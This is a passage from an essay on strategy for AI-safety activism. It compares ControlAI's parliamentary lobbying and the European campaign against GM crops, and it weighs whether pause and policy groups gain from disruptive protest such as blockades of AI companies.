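The comparison is less favourable to ControlAI if we count only members of the House of Commons. Thirty-two of its supporters sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, and about half of the rest were in the House of Lords. That leaves around 46 MPs, or 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, though it started with a well-known issue and newspaper support. ControlAI's result is still impressive for three lobbyists who started with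 no contacts and an unfamiliar subject.

Getting MPs' signatures also doesn't guarantee a law. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, the most successful of the eight, got 412 MPs to sign a motion and won the Climate Change Act of 2008. Around 200,000 people had written to their MPs, which supports PauseAI's view that lobbyists need voters behind them. ControlAI mostly reaches ordinary members of Parliament, while companies talk to ministers. lgonza counted 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

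ControlAI talks only about extinction because it thinks a vague dislike of AI leads to half-measures. A contributor to *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, a forum debate, argued similarly that a poor climate law usually still cuts some emissions, but a poor AI law might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. McCoy, by contrast, thinks protests about jobs and children will draw crowds that protests about extinction cannot. Both views could be right, since the message that draws the most people to a protest may not be a good basis for drafting a law.

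Miotti and colleagues put their chance of achieving an international ban at about 10 per cent with $50 million a year, and about 30 per cent with $500 million. These figures are judgements, not calculations from past results. They argue that the campaign has an advantage because almost nobody wants to die, though politicians may doubt that the danger is real, or may fear China more.

### The campaign against genetically modified crops

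European activists stopped genetically modified (GM) crops, a profitable technology, without waiting for a disaster. *Go Mobilize* (2023), by Charlie Harrison, examines their campaign to see whether protests could win an American pause on AI. Harrison surveyed six historians for the study and had also taken part in AI protests.

The activists wanted shops to stop selling GM food and governments to stop approving GM crops. They used almost the whole range of tactics. They handed out leaflets, occupied the offices of the seed company Monsanto dressed as superheroes, blocked ships and destroyed crops in trial fields. Harrison found no protests of tens of thousands of people in the late 1990s, but the results came quickly:

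- From 1996 to 1999, opposition rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.
- In 1997 several governments banned GM crops that the European Union had approved.
- In March 1998 the supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients, and its main competitors followed within about a year.
- In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any more GM crops, which began an unofficial moratorium across the European Union.

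It is hard to say how much the protests achieved, let alone which tactic worked best, because circumstances also favored the protesters. Mad cow disease had frightened people about food in 1996, the cloning of Dolly the sheep made headlines the next year, and Green parties were in government in several countries. Field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The destruction of crops made trials more expensive to guard, but companies also had little reason to test crops they might never be allowed to sell.

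AI campaigners have some advantages over opponents of GM food. Many AI researchers share their fears, whereas scientists broadly consider GM food safe. Harrison thought the biggest obstacle to a pause was that no party or politician in power clearly supported one. The Sanders–Casar bill has partly removed that obstacle, although it still needs a majority and a president's signature.

The differences that weaken the comparison are more serious. GM food offered shoppers very little, and supermarkets could replace it with ordinary food at a modest cost. People use AI every day, and its developers would lose far more by stopping. Each European country could keep GM crops out of its own fields without anyone else's agreement. By 2018 Europe grew them on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. That was a victory for Europeans who wanted no GM crops around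 them, but an AI moratorium that stopped development in Europe while America carried on would do little for people who fear extinction.

Disruption may also be riskier for AI campaigners than it was for anti-GM activists. Those activists had no allies inside Monsanto to alienate, whereas many employees of AI companies want ways to slow development. Harrison advised against sabotaging chip production and suggested that groups consider disrupting prominent AI events, but admitted that this too could alienate sympathetic researchers.

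### What academics think of disruption

Academic experts favour disruption more than many AI campaigners do. Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023) asked 120 of them, mostly in sociology and political science, what makes movements succeed. Among tactics and strategies, they ranked "the strategic use of nonviolent disruptive tactics" most important, above ambitious goals and a focus on media coverage.

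Their support depended on whether the public backed the cause. For issues with high public awareness and support, such as climate change, 69 per cent thought disruptive tactics were effective. For issues with high awareness but low support, such as opposition to vaccines, only 30 per cent did.

In American polls, a majority supports a pause but not a permanent ban. The experts' condition therefore fits PauseAI, which rejects disruption, much better than Stop AI, which has used it, and it fits mandatory safety standards best. Colin Davis of the University of Bristol explained in his response that when the public already agrees with a movement, the movement's task may be to draw attention to the gap between public opinion and policy. He also warned against softening demands to win over politicians.

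The survey collected opinions and did not measure what disruption achieved. The word "strategic" also makes the most popular answer attractive, because few people would call a blockade strategic if they expected it to fail. Several respondents objected that everything depends on context. The survey is a good reason to take disruption seriously, but a group can't rely on it to decide whether to carry out a particular blockade.

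### Two decisions about a blockade

Suppose two American groups are each considering a one-morning blockade of an AI company's entrance. One wants a pause, and the other wants a state law requiring safety testing and incident reports. The table shows the likely effects and the basis for each estimate.

| | Pause group | Policy-focused group | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A federal pause, then a treaty | Passage of one state bill | Assumed |
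| Audience | Undecided members of Congress, and voters who like a pause but don't vote on it | The committee chair and the governor | Judgement |
| Support for the group | Falls | Falls | Studies of other causes |
| Support for the demand | Small change in either direction | Small change in either direction | Studies, which conflict |
| Prominence of the issue | Rises, at least briefly | Rises, but the bill is already on the agenda | Studies for the rise; judgement for its value |
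| Other AI groups | Little change or a small gain | Little change, but harder to tell from pause groups | Studies for the first; judgement for the second |
| Elite response | Company refuses; few new sponsors in Congress | Legislators could afford to agree, but the sponsor may back away | Cost model and judgement |
| Repression | Arrests likely | Arrests likely | Studies of policing; San Francisco cases |

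The pause group should hold a lawful rally instead of a blockade. Its demand is already popular, so it needs to turn agreement into votes. A blockade mostly produces attention, and it targets a company, which can't pass a law or sign a treaty. Attention is also easier to get now than it was in 2023. In 2026, for example, Sanders planned a closed briefing on AI's dangers for members of both parties, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

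The time activists would lose to arrests is easy to overlook. If police arrest ten people and each spends ten working days on the case, they lose 100 days, or nearly five months of full-time work for one person. ControlAI's American staff briefed more than 90 congressional offices, at a rate of 8 to 18 per person each month, depending on whether Miotti and colleagues or lgonza give the correct timescale. At that rate, 100 days would be enough for about 40 to 90 briefings. Volunteers would probably manage fewer, but the blockade would still have to achieve a lot to be a better use of their time.

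The group should reconsider if an experiment compared an AI blockade with both a march and no protest, and found that the blockade made voters care more about a pause without reducing their support for it. The case for blockades would also be stronger if Congress and the press ignored a pause for a long time while the public still favoured it. If Stop AI's blockades helped PauseAI, that would be a reason to welcome Stop AI's existence, but it wouldn't be a reason to copy its tactics.

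In theory, the policy-focused group has a better case for disruption than the pause group, because its demand is popular and easy to grant. But California passed a law of this kind in 2025 without any blockades, so the group has good reason to think ordinary lobbying can work.

A policy-focused group also has more to lose if its members are arrested for blocking a door. A committee chair who has to answer questions about the arrests may decide to work with somebody else. This is a judgement, since no study has measured how legislators react when a group they are working with does this. An organisation as small as Encode would struggle if one of its staff spent a year in and out of court. The group should keep lobbying and ask supporters in the chair's district to call or visit. It should not secretly encourage another group to do the blocking, because if this were exposed, it would lose the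 separate identity that lets moderates benefit from radicals.

A policy-focused group's choice of tactics could change if one official blocked a vote on a popular bill for a whole session and lobbying had clearly failed. The group should poll voters in the official's district to find out whom they would blame for a disruptive protest. If they would blame the official, a sit-in at the official's office would make more sense than a blockade of an AI company, because the official could end the sit-in by scheduling a vote.
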